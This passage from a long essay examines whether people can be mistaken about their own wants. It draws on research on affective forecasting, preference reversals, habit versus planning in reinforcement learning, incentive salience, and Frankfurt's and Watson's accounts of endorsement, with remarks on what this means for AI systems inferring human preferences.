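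The swaps don't quite show this. In ordinary training, the developer records the worker's original click, and nobody swaps the answers afterward. Wu's result is better evidence against relying on the reasons people write after they click. The workers' preferences may also have been weak to begin with. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%.

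### Do people want things they won't like?

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson use the word *miswanting* for wanting something that you won't like when you get it. They trace it to mistakes in *affective forecasting*, which means predicting how you will feel. With Elizabeth Dunn, they studied students at an American university that assigned them by lottery to houses for the rest of their degrees. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one. A year later, those in the desirable houses were hardly any happier than the rest. In their forecasts, the students had thought mostly about the buildings and locations, which differed a lot between houses, and too little about their social lives, which didn't.

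In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that many experiments exaggerate these errors, because researchers ask people how they will feel about an event and later ask only how they feel in general. Someone can be very unhappy about an election result but fairly happy overall, since she doesn't think about the election all day. Levine's team found that people were much more accurate when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without this flaw. It seems that people do make these errors, but that the errors are smaller than the early experiments suggested.

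As with the woman who expects the videos to relax her, a wrong forecast of a feeling makes a want mistaken only if the person was after that feeling. A student who wanted the desirable house to be happier was wrong about how to become happier, but one who wanted it because she loves old buildings got what she wanted, however happy she was a year later. Gilbert and Wilson's work therefore supports the weak form of the peer view, which allows for mistakes about means, at least as well as it supports the idea of true wants in general.

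### What if the question creates the preference?

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. When asked to choose between the bets, many people took the safer one, but when asked to price each bet, the same people often asked for more money for the riskier one. This pattern is called a *preference reversal*. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

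Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit the finding, partly by paying people according to their decisions to give them a reason to think carefully, but the reversals persisted.

The usual explanation is that people setting a price pay more attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while people choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. If this is right, most participants didn't have a preference between the bets until someone asked for one, and how they were asked influenced which preference they formed. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*.

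Constructed preferences support neither the idea of a true want nor the peer view. If a woman had no preference between the two bets before the experiment, her choice and her price can't misreport one, so she isn't an example of someone who is mistaken about what she wants. She isn't a good example for the peer view either, because a preference for the riskier bet that arose when the experimenter mentioned prices wasn't competing with anything beforehand. She presumably did want money already, but both bets serve that want about equally well. Pricing and choosing needn't be competing wants either, because they are two ways of evaluating a bet and can serve the same goal.

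These results don't show that people construct all their wants this way. Most participants had never thought about such bets and had little reason to care which one they got. The woman on the sofa, by contrast, has wanted for months to go to sleep earlier, would say so however anyone asked her, and is upset when she doesn't manage it. On most of those evenings she has also wanted to watch videos, without anyone asking her what she wanted. An answer that stays the same over a long time and across different questions is more likely to reflect a want that existed before the question. An AI system that asks each user for a single comparison can't distinguish such a want from one constructed in response to the question.

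### Could people be learning what they value?

To find a clear case of someone being wrong about what she wants, we need an account of wanting that separates it from what she says, chooses and feels. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, proposed one in 2024. They started from the way people ordinarily talk about their wants. People say that they thought they wanted something but found it dull when they tried it, or that they pursued a goal for years and now think they were only following a social script. They talk as if they had held false beliefs about their own values.

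Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats a person's values as something it can't observe directly but can estimate from evidence, much as a doctor judges an infection from the patient's temperature. The evidence is reward, the brain's signal that something is good or bad, which we often experience as pleasure or displeasure. Because reward is only evidence of value, a person can misinterpret it.

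In their example, a woman tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that she values them. When she learns that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values them. She then learns that they are very healthy and raises her estimate without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her. This makes her disgust weaker evidence about her values, so she partly reverses the earlier reduction.

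Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. If the pavement is wet, it may have rained, but you have less reason to think so once you learn that the sprinkler was on. In the same way, the woman has less reason to think she dislikes escamoles once she has another explanation for her disgust.

The account explains how people could be sincere about what they want and still be wrong, and why working out what they want can feel like an investigation. It doesn't establish that there is anything to find. Wentworth and Lorell later added that people reason *as though* they had real values to learn about, and that whether they do is a separate question. They compared this to a program built to assume it is inside a computer game, when its only input is a webcam in a flat. The program would keep estimating the positions of game pieces that don't exist.

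In one of their examples of a false belief, a teenager is convinced that something is the highest purpose of human life and is embarrassed by this as an adult. A critic replied that the teenager's values had changed, and compared this to wine maturing in a barrel, which isn't becoming what it always was. He also thought that someone who tries a new thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about her values. Another commenter observed that people often say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, without suggesting that they were mistaken at the time.

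We can sometimes tell whether someone was mistaken about what he wanted or his values changed by asking whether information alone would have changed his mind. Suppose a teenager thought that nothing mattered except being a touring musician, because he imagined that life as complete freedom. If an honest description of the late nights and long drives would have put him off, he was mistaken about what he wanted. If he knew about them and didn't care until he was thirty and had children, his values probably changed. Often we can't tell which happened, since a month on tour would teach him what the life is like and might also change what he cares about.

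The escamoles raise a similar problem. The critic thought it made no sense to ask whether someone who likes them had always liked them. Another commenter answered that she may always have had a tendency to like them if she tried them. That is plausible, and she could be wrong about having that tendency. But if she believes she would hate escamoles when she would love them, she has made a wrong forecast of the kind Gilbert and Wilson studied, not a mistake about what she wants now.

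A more serious difficulty is deciding which rewards count as evidence. One commenter imagined someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when he is ill. He could say that the illness is interfering with his reward signals, or that he values singing only when he is healthy. Both explanations fit everything he has felt, and no further evidence could show which is right. A defender of the account replied that this uncertainty is normal for quantities we can't observe directly. Even if we knew the speed of every particle in a gas, the standard statistical model would leave a little uncertainty about the temperature, and temperature is still a useful idea.

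However, little uncertainty remains about the temperature, while the woman on the sofa may still be entirely unsure what she truly wants. She could attribute her attraction to the videos to engineers who designed the app to hold her attention, in which case it is weak evidence that she values them. She could also attribute her resolution at noon to health advice she has absorbed, in which case it is weak evidence that she values sleep. To decide between these explanations, she must already know which influences express her values and which interfere with them. The account's defender attributed differences in such judgments to starting assumptions somehow built into people's brains. If that is right, two people with exactly the same pleasures and regrets could reach opposite conclusions about what they truly want, and both could have reasoned correctly.

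## Does the brain contain rival systems with goals of their own?

The first two premises of the peer view are that what a person says and does comes from several processes, each pursuing something, and that each process sometimes wins control. Neuroscientists can partly check these claims. They have good evidence that animals and people choose in more than one way, but a way of choosing doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own.

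### Poisoned cheese and runaway food

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese. An experimenter then feeds it cheese in another cage and makes it ill afterwards, so that it no longer wants cheese. Will the rat still press the lever when it returns?

Under model-based control, it won't. It remembers that pressing brings cheese, it now finds cheese disgusting, and it can put these together without trying the lever again. Under model-free control, it will. It has kept a running score of how well pressing has turned out, but no record of what pressing brings. In the simplest version, it updates the score after each press like this:

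new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the rat learns. The score rises when a reward is better than the score and falls when the reward is worse. The rat fell ill in a different cage, so nothing has happened at the lever to lower the score, which is now out of date.

Real rats both plan and act out of habit. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, describe experiments in which animals learned to perform one action for one food and another action for a second food. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness, and some animals avoided the action that had earned it. After very long training, however, rats kept performing that action. People who have practised a task for long enough also respond less to changes in what it earns them. Having both methods is useful because planning is accurate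 but slow. A predator can plan while it stalks its prey, but the prey has to flee immediately when attacked.

Pavlovian responses are less flexible still, because a cue triggers approach or withdrawal regardless of what the response achieves. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it. If a chick walked away from the cup, the cup followed at twice the chick's speed, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks mostly failed to learn this and kept chasing the cup. An animal that planned ahead would have turned round. An animal that repeated whatever had got it food would eventually have turned round too, because running towards the cup never worked.

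### How can experimenters tell planning from habit in people?

Researchers can't easily make people ill to put them off a food, so many use a game called the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a version about space travel. The player chooses one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and chooses one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning.

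The most informative trials are those in which a ship lands on the planet it rarely visits. Say the blue ship normally flies to the red planet, but this time it lands on the green one and an alien there gives a reward. Someone who plans will switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to return her to the green planet. Someone who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will take the blue ship again. If the alien gives nothing, the planner will tend to stay with the blue ship and the repeater will tend to switch.

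People usually combine repetition and planning. Winning makes them more likely to take the same ship again, but how much more depends on whether the flight was a usual one. Researchers can fit a mathematical model to a player's choices to estimate the balance on a scale from 0 (all repetition) to 1 (all planning). In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), people with alcohol use disorder averaged 0.63, and the severity of the disorder made no detectable difference. The balance can also shift within one person. When players had to hold numbers in mind during the game, they showed almost no sign of planning.

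This result supports the idea of rival forecasts but not of rival goals, so it is weaker evidence for the peer view than it first appears. Two processes influence the same choice, and each sometimes prevails, but both are directed at getting treasure. They differ over which spaceship is the better way to get it, much as two drivers might choose different routes to the same station. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe a stored score and a plan as two ways of estimating the same quantity, long-run value.

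The spaceship game may not measure habit very well either. Kool and colleagues simulated players who planned to different degrees and found that planning more didn't earn them more treasure. The same was true of 197 real players. A player who stops planning may therefore have noticed that it isn't worth the effort. The review *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) also warns that people's performance depends heavily on the instructions they receive, so someone who seems to act out of habit may not have understood how the spaceships work.

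### Do we always like what we want?

Research on cues comes closer to finding a rival goal. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "liking", which is pleasure, from "wanting", or *incentive salience*, which is the pull that a cue exerts on behaviour. He puts both words in quotation marks because neither has quite its everyday meaning. A rat shows "liking" when it licks its lips at a sweet taste, and "wanting" when it can't stay away from a lever that signals sugar.

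Wanting and liking can occur without each other. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Some drug users seem to have the opposite problem, and crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

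In an experiment that Dayan and Berridge describe, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that one lever signalled a squirt of sugar water into the mouth and another a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats couldn't avoid either squirt. They nibbled the sugar lever, but when the salt lever came out of the wall they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite side of the cage.

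On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made them crave salt, which they had never been short of. When the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grabbed and gnawed it. They approached it more than ten times as much as during training, and almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. They had not tasted the salt water again, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change.

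A stored score can't explain this, because the rats had only had bad experiences with the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian responses can use a model too: the lever brings salt to mind, and the state of the body determines how attractive salt is. A less surprising explanation is that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up, had eaten food that tasted a little salty, and had generalised from this. Even then, the lever's attraction would have depended on the rats' current needs as well as on what had happened at the lever.

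Animals don't always adjust so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty. In related work by Balleine, rats that had learned to work for food while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Their lever pressing and their use of the flap therefore support opposite conclusions about whether they wanted food.

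The difference may depend on how close the food is. The lever in the salt experiment appeared seconds before the squirt, but the rats working for food had to press a lever and then walk to the flap. Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was near the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Closeness may have the opposite effect on the woman with the phone. She thinks of the videos without much interest at noon, when the phone is in her bag, but wants to watch them at eleven, when the screen is in her hand.

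### Is the pull of a cue a goal?

If wanting salt means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it, the rats gnawing the salt lever didn't clearly want salt, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced any. A creature pursuing a goal should also be willing to give up a method that never works. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sugar lever even if doing so had reduced their supply of sugar, and Hershberger's chicks did persist under such conditions.

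But the pull was more than a blind reflex, because it was directed at salt in particular and appeared when the body needed salt. In an animal that can plan, such a pull can also start a plan. A smoker who sees a lighter may check which shops are open, look for change and walk half a mile in the rain for cigarettes. By then her craving has all the usual signs of a want, including that she pursues its object flexibly, with the same ability to plan that she would use to catch a train.

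Kool and colleagues describe evidence that people often combine the processes in this way. Nobody could compare every possible goal before deciding what to do next, so we seem to pick goals partly by how rewarding they have been in similar situations, then plan how to reach them. A journalist who arrives at work decides to get an interview because getting interviews has usually been worthwhile. She then plans how to get one, which depends on whether she needs to talk to a president or a dissident. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested the idea with a modified two-step task. When players aimed for one planet but ended up somewhere else and won, the reward strengthened their goal of reaching the first planet, so they became more likely to aim for it again, even by a different route.

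If people form goals like this, it's hard to say which system a goal belongs to. The stored value selected the interview, the planner worked out the phone calls, and the journalist needed both. The pull of a cue is the peer view's best candidate for a competitor, but it becomes a full competitor only by using the same abilities as its supposed rival.

### Does the brain value now and later separately?

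In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues concluded that separate brain systems value immediate and delayed rewards. They scanned people who were choosing between a smaller gift voucher soon and a larger one later. Areas rich in dopamine, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the vouchers was available that same day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to all the choices, and they were relatively more active when people chose to wait. This would fit the woman's night well, with one system valuing videos now and another valuing a clear head tomorrow.

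Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) doubted that the brain has a separate impulsive system. If people value immediate rewards more, an area that tracks value in general will also be more active when an immediate reward is on offer. To separate the two explanations, they asked people to choose between $20 now and larger amounts after delays of up to six months, and used the choices to work out how quickly each person's valuation fell with delay. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex fell at the same rate, steeply in impatient people and gently in patient ones. If these areas belonged to an impulsive system that responded mainly to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen faster than the person's valuation.

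This is strong evidence against McClure's interpretation of those areas, because it tests a prediction on which the two accounts differ. Kable and Glimcher showed that being torn between an immediate reward and a later one doesn't require a separate brain area for each side. Their result is weaker evidence that the brain has a single valuing system, because a signal that matches a person's final choices may only reflect the outcome of a competition elsewhere in the brain. O'Doherty and colleagues also note that researchers have found value signals in many other places, including the amygdala and areas that prepare movements, and that some theories of choice don't involve value signals at all.

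### Are habits a system at all?

In the standard account, model-free learning produces habits and model-based learning produces deliberate action. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn think this account has misled researchers. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) points out that planning is a collection of abilities. A planner has to identify a goal, know what leads to what, search for a route and carry it out. If any of these fails, the result can look like habit. A rat that keeps pressing for poisoned cheese may have an out-of-date score for pressing, or it may have failed to bring the cheese to mind. Researchers can also mistake simple learning for planning, because a simple learner with a good memory can adapt so quickly that it seems to plan.

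The two kinds of control also share parts. Both need some way to turn a slice of apple into a number for how good it is, which depends on hunger, the season and much else. If they share that step, an AI couldn't read off the planner's values and discard the rest, as Muehlhauser hoped it could, because the other kind of control would use those values too. Brain recordings also suggest that the two aren't fully separate. Collins and Cockburn cite studies in which dopamine signals, which researchers had thought were part of model-free learning, contained information that only a model could supply.

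Some researchers think the more important division is between learned predictions and inborn reactions to them, such as a tendency to find salt attractive when the body lacks it. On this view, someone who reaches for his nails to bite them has some idea of what he is doing, just as he does when he sets off to buy sweets. Both ideas come from what his brain has learned about the world, and they differ mainly in how far ahead he is looking. The rats' sudden interest in the salt lever would then be an inborn reaction to a learned prediction, and calling it "model-based" would wrongly group it with planning a journey.

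Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig have a different objection, which matters more for the peer view. In *Habits without values* (2019), they built a computer model in which doing something makes you more likely to do it again, whether or not it went well. Although the model has no score for how rewarding an action is, it reproduces the main signs of habit, including continuing to work for a food that has lost its value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea back to William James, among others. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites some support from the brain, where dopamine in one part of the striatum seems to signal how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected a reward was.

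Recent experiments on people also suggest that habits of this kind exist. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues had 60 people press keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions that nobody had told the participants about. Occasionally two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance, and sometimes the sequence led towards the worse one.

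Wagner and colleagues modelled the habit by counting how often a person had pressed each key after the same two key presses she had just made. Habits had more influence the more often people had repeated the sequence. But people held back the habit when it pointed to the worse target and used it when it pointed to the better one, even with barely half a second to respond. This fits poorly with the idea that a habit seizes control from a slower, wiser planner. The habits were only two days old, though, and concerned which key to press, so they may be much easier to restrain than a three-year habit of picking up a phone every night.

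Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people learning which actions earned rewards. A combination of quick short-term memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their choices best, and neither part worked like standard model-free learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports a partly similar result for people choosing repeatedly among four options. The latest reward replaced the value of the option they had just chosen, as if they remembered only that reward. But the values of the other options changed gradually, so something like a running score remained.

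Psychologists who study everyday habits would accept much of this but still defend a separate habit system. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that familiar surroundings can bring an action to mind directly, without any goal, even a hidden one. They add that behaviour need not be entirely goal-directed or entirely habitual. If they and Miller's group are right, the first premise of the peer view is too strong, because some of the processes that move a person have no goal. The woman who unlocks her phone because she always does when she sits down has a habit that competes with her wish to sleep, but the habit has no want behind it to weigh against that wish.

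### Who decides which process wins?

The second premise is that each process sometimes wins control. Kool and colleagues think this is closer to a decision about effort than to a fight. They changed the two-step task so that planning earned more, then made some rounds worth five times as many points. People planned more in those rounds. In the original task, where planning earns nothing extra, multiplying the points made no difference to how much people planned. People seem to learn roughly how much planning is worth in a given task and adjust their effort accordingly.

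If something in the brain weighs up the processes, we can ask what controls it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) raises this problem for theories in which a supervisor overrules habits, because the supervisor would need another supervisor to control when it stepped in, and so on. Kool and colleagues avoid the regress by suggesting that the brain stores a simple score for each way of choosing and updates it with experience, like the rat's score for the lever. If so, the woman plans less on tired evenings when planning hasn't seemed worth the effort, and nothing inside her head decides at eleven o'clock between the planner and the habit.

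The processes also train each other. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto in which people played a two-stage game and learned that option A was better than option B at the first stage. They then practised only the second stage and found that A led to the worse place. Finally, they went back to the first stage, and the researchers told them that only their first-stage choices would now earn money. People shifted towards B, even though a careful planner should have ignored what happened at the second stage, and so should a pure habit learner, who had never got the poor result after choosing A.

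The most likely explanation is that the participants had replayed the game in their heads, and that this changed their habits. A short rest before the final test made the shift larger, and a distracting task while they were learning about the second stage made it smaller. Distraction during the final test had no effect, so they probably weren't planning by then. What looks like a habit can therefore reflect a good deal of earlier thought. If the woman once worked out that videos were the easiest way to unwind after a bad day, and thought about it often enough, her plan may have become the habit that now keeps her up.

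Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, propose that feelings such as guilt do some of this training. In their example, someone on a diet eats a piece of pie at a buffet, enjoys it and then feels guilty. The planner has estimated how good each situation is for the person's long-term prospects, and the guilt passes this estimate on to the habit learner as an extra penalty. The general formula is

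extra reward = γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The extra reward is positive when things have improved and negative when they have got worse. A mathematical theorem guarantees that bonuses and penalties of this form never change which course of action is best overall, but they can help a simple learner find it much sooner. In a simulated maze, a learner with sufficiently accurate bonuses found the shortest path on its first attempt.

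Krueger and Griffiths tested this only on simulated learners, so it's a suggestion about what guilt might do. If they are right, the same planning produced both the woman's resolution at noon and her regret at seven in the morning, and an assistant that counted both as evidence in favour of sleep would be counting one estimate twice. The formula also can't be used to check whether that estimate is right, because it takes the worth of the pie and the diet as given and only helps bring habits into line with them.

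### Could a brain scan show which want is hers?

The woman might open an app at eleven because her friends used to post there in the evenings, though most of them have since left. If a stored value drives her, it is an out-of-date estimate of how rewarding the app will be, so it is wrong as a prediction. An assistant could reasonably tell her that she has opened the app on twelve evenings this month and closed it within a minute on eleven of them. If the habit is pure repetition, there is no estimate to correct, but she also loses nothing she wanted when somebody helps her break it.

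It's different if the videos attract her the way the lever attracted the salt-deprived rats. After a day of doing what other people asked, she may badly need an hour that belongs to her, and seeing the phone may draw her toward one. This pull has its own goal, rather than being an inaccurate forecast of something else. She may even plan around it by charging the phone beside the sofa. This is the kind of competitor the peer view describes, and it would still be her own desire even if it were shown to depend on dopamine.

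Kable and Glimcher's results suggest that the brain may combine everything into one signal. Her tiredness, the next video and the early meeting would all contribute to it, and at eleven the total would favour the phone. There would be no stale value to correct and no second agent to negotiate with. But at noon the total favoured sleep, and we can't work out which total to respect just from knowing that there is a single signal. The peer view can still be right, because it needs wants that conflict, and wants can conflict over time within one system.

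The evidence so far partly supports each picture, and the balance probably varies among people who stay up late. Better scans could show which is at work on a given evening, which would be useful because a stale habit and a strong need call for different help. They couldn't show which want is the woman's own, because every process they revealed would be in her brain. We could decide that she is her prefrontal cortex, or whichever part evolved last, or whichever part usually determines what she does, but we would be choosing a rule that didn't come from the scans.

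Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling heavily when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and usually stop when they come off them. Most of us would say that such a patient never really wanted to gamble, because the urge began when he took the drugs, he had never been a gambler before, and he is horrified by it himself. Our judgment doesn't depend on where in his brain the urge arose, since much the same circuits make him want his dinner and look forward to seeing his grandchildren.

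## Is a desire more truly yours if you endorse it?

The patient who is horrified by his gambling wants to gamble but also wants to stop wanting to, which may be why the urge seems not to be his. Endorsement is the best-known candidate for the criterion that, according to the peer view, nobody has found. It relies on the patient's own attitude to his desires, so nobody else has to rank them. If it works, the fourth step of the argument for the peer view is false.

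### Three addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its standard form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt was mostly interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. For example, someone curious about addiction might want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting the craving to make him take any.

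Frankfurt imagined three men with the same addiction, all of whom give in to it every time. The *unwilling addict* hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The *wanton* may have the same conflicting desires, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to bring his craving back if it began to fade.

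Frankfurt accepted that the unwilling addict's desire to take the drug and his desire to abstain are both his. But by siding with the desire to abstain, the addict "makes one of them more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict can't say this, although his craving has the same physical cause and is just as hard to resist.

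Frankfurt set no conditions on why a person endorses a desire. She may do so with or without moral reasons, even on a whim. This keeps other people's values out of the test, which helps if we want to know what *she* wants. But if she endorsed a desire on a whim, it is hard to see why her endorsement should settle which of her desires is truly hers.

At noon, the woman who meant to be asleep by eleven is in much the same position as the unwilling addict, though videos are presumably easier to resist than a drug. At eleven, she could resemble any of the three addicts. If she has lost track of time, she neither endorses nor rejects her desire to keep watching. If she keeps thinking that she ought to stop, she is still unwilling. But she may also think that she has given the whole day to other people, and wish she could enjoy one hour without worrying about the morning. That wish is also a second-order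 desire, this time in favour of watching the videos.

### Is it just one more desire?

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a person should care about her second-order desires any more than the wanton cares about his first-order ones. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order desire before it can represent the person, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end.

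A second-order desire is about how a conflict between desires should end, but that alone doesn't give it more authority. Suppose two flatmates disagree about the heating, and one adds that her preference should decide the matter. She now has an opinion about how to settle the argument as well as about the temperature, but she has no more authority than before.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that when someone identifies with a desire decisively, without reservation or conflict, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. A man fully committed to concentrating on his work can reply that no further question remains about whether he wants to want to want it. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go any higher. He added that if the commitment is what matters, people could commit directly to a course of action, and second-order desires would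 be unnecessary.

Watson distinguished valuing something from merely desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, even though she sees nothing good in doing so. More often, people do value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they value it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. In the sense of "wants" that interested him, a person most wants what she most values.

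This avoids the regress, because a person who asks what is worth doing is thinking about the world and doesn't need a further attitude toward her own attitudes. It is also closer to how people deliberate. The woman planning her evening thinks about the meeting tomorrow, and only wants to act on her desire for sleep because she has already decided that sleep would be better.

However, asking her in a cool moment favours the want for sleep, just as asking her at noon does. Watson noticed a related difficulty with desires that influence judgement while they last. People sincerely think that what they want is worthwhile, then regret it afterwards. He admitted that this makes it harder to say what someone's values are. We could call the woman's judgement at eleven distorted, but someone else could say that her judgement is distorted at noon, when she can't feel how badly she will need an hour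 to herself.

Watson also argued that people can't step back from all their values at once. You can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if you rejected them all you would have no standpoint left. That seems right, but it shows only that a person needs some values, not that her values are more truly hers than what she loves or fears. Watson acknowledged that someone's values may conflict in ways she can't resolve. If the woman values both a clear head and an hour of freedom, both of her wants count as values under his distinction, so it gives no way to choose between them.

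### Can wholeheartedness stop the regress?

Frankfurt later returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, where he compared reflecting on a desire to adding up a column of figures. You could check the total forever, but if you are confident that another check would give the same answer, you have a good reason to stop. A person can likewise stop asking whether she approves of a desire once she is confident that more thought wouldn't change her mind. In *The Faintest Passion*, he added that she can be wholehearted without yet another desire, as long as she understands her own state of mind and has no interest in changing it.

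This stops the regress, since having no interest in change isn't a further desire that needs approval. But the comparison with arithmetic assumes that there is a fact about which desire is a person's own, and the peer view denies this. A total is right or wrong whether or not anyone checks it, and checking is useful because it tends to reveal which. If there is no such fact about desires, the end of a person's reflection shows only that she has stopped changing her mind. A prisoner may stop wanting to leave after twenty years, understand perfectly well how this happened, and have no interest in wanting anything else. It still isn't obvious that he has discovered what he truly wants.

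Wholeheartedness also helps least when a person's wants conflict, which is when people most need an answer. If the woman is torn all evening, she isn't wholehearted about either sleeping or staying up. If she is wholehearted at noon about sleeping and at eleven about staying up, each want passes the test in turn.

Endorsement may still matter in another way. If the unwilling addict asks a friend to throw away his drugs, his request gives her a new reason to do so, because people are generally entitled to ask for help with their own lives. That reason doesn't depend on whether his wish to abstain is the truer one. But it is less secure than a reason based on a true want would be, because he can withdraw the request. If he demands the drugs back an hour later, she will have to decide what to do.

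### Why couldn't Huck turn Jim in?

Frankfurt and Watson both side with the part of a person that reflects and judges. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) drew philosophers' attention to a case in which that part is badly wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he believes, like everyone he grew up with, that helping a slave escape is stealing. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two men looking for runaways ask him about the man on the raft, he can't bring himself to do it. He tells them the man is white and leads them to think he is Huck's father and has smallpox. Afterwards Huck feels that he has done wrong.

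Huck's behaviour has the structure of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. On Watson's account, Huck seems to value returning Jim to his owner, but his kindness stops him. Frankfurt's account gives much the same result if Huck wants to act on his conscience. Most readers think instead that Huck's kindness shows what he is really like.

Watson could reply that not everything that sounds like a moral judgement is a value. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty about it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married, and Watson treated this guilt as no more a value than hunger is. Huck's conscience may be similar. But the man has come to his own, different judgement, whereas Huck, if asked calmly what a decent boy would do, would still say that a decent boy would give Jim up.

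Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, argued more generally that reason has no special claim to be the self. Appetites and feelings count as well as principles. An action expresses the person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are *integrated*, meaning deep and not in conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. On this account, Huck's kindness can express him even though he disapproves of it, if it fits with his friendship with Jim and much else he cares about. An out-of-character impulse, like the mother's urge, expresses very little of the person who has it.

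Whether Huck fits this description depends on how one reads the novel. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly have drawn from it, particularly given the final part. Jim is a captive again, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly complicated plan to free him, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. A boy whose deepest attitude was respect for Jim might have objected more strongly. Still, Arpaly and Schroeder's point requires only that some people's kindness runs deeper than their principles, which is surely true.

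Their account is an improvement in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the calm, articulate part of someone is the real person. The woman's wish for an hour to herself could count as truly hers even if she never defends it at noon. But integration is a matter of degree, and both of her wants may be well integrated. Sleep fits with her work and her health, and the free hour fits with her dislike of having other people organise her time.

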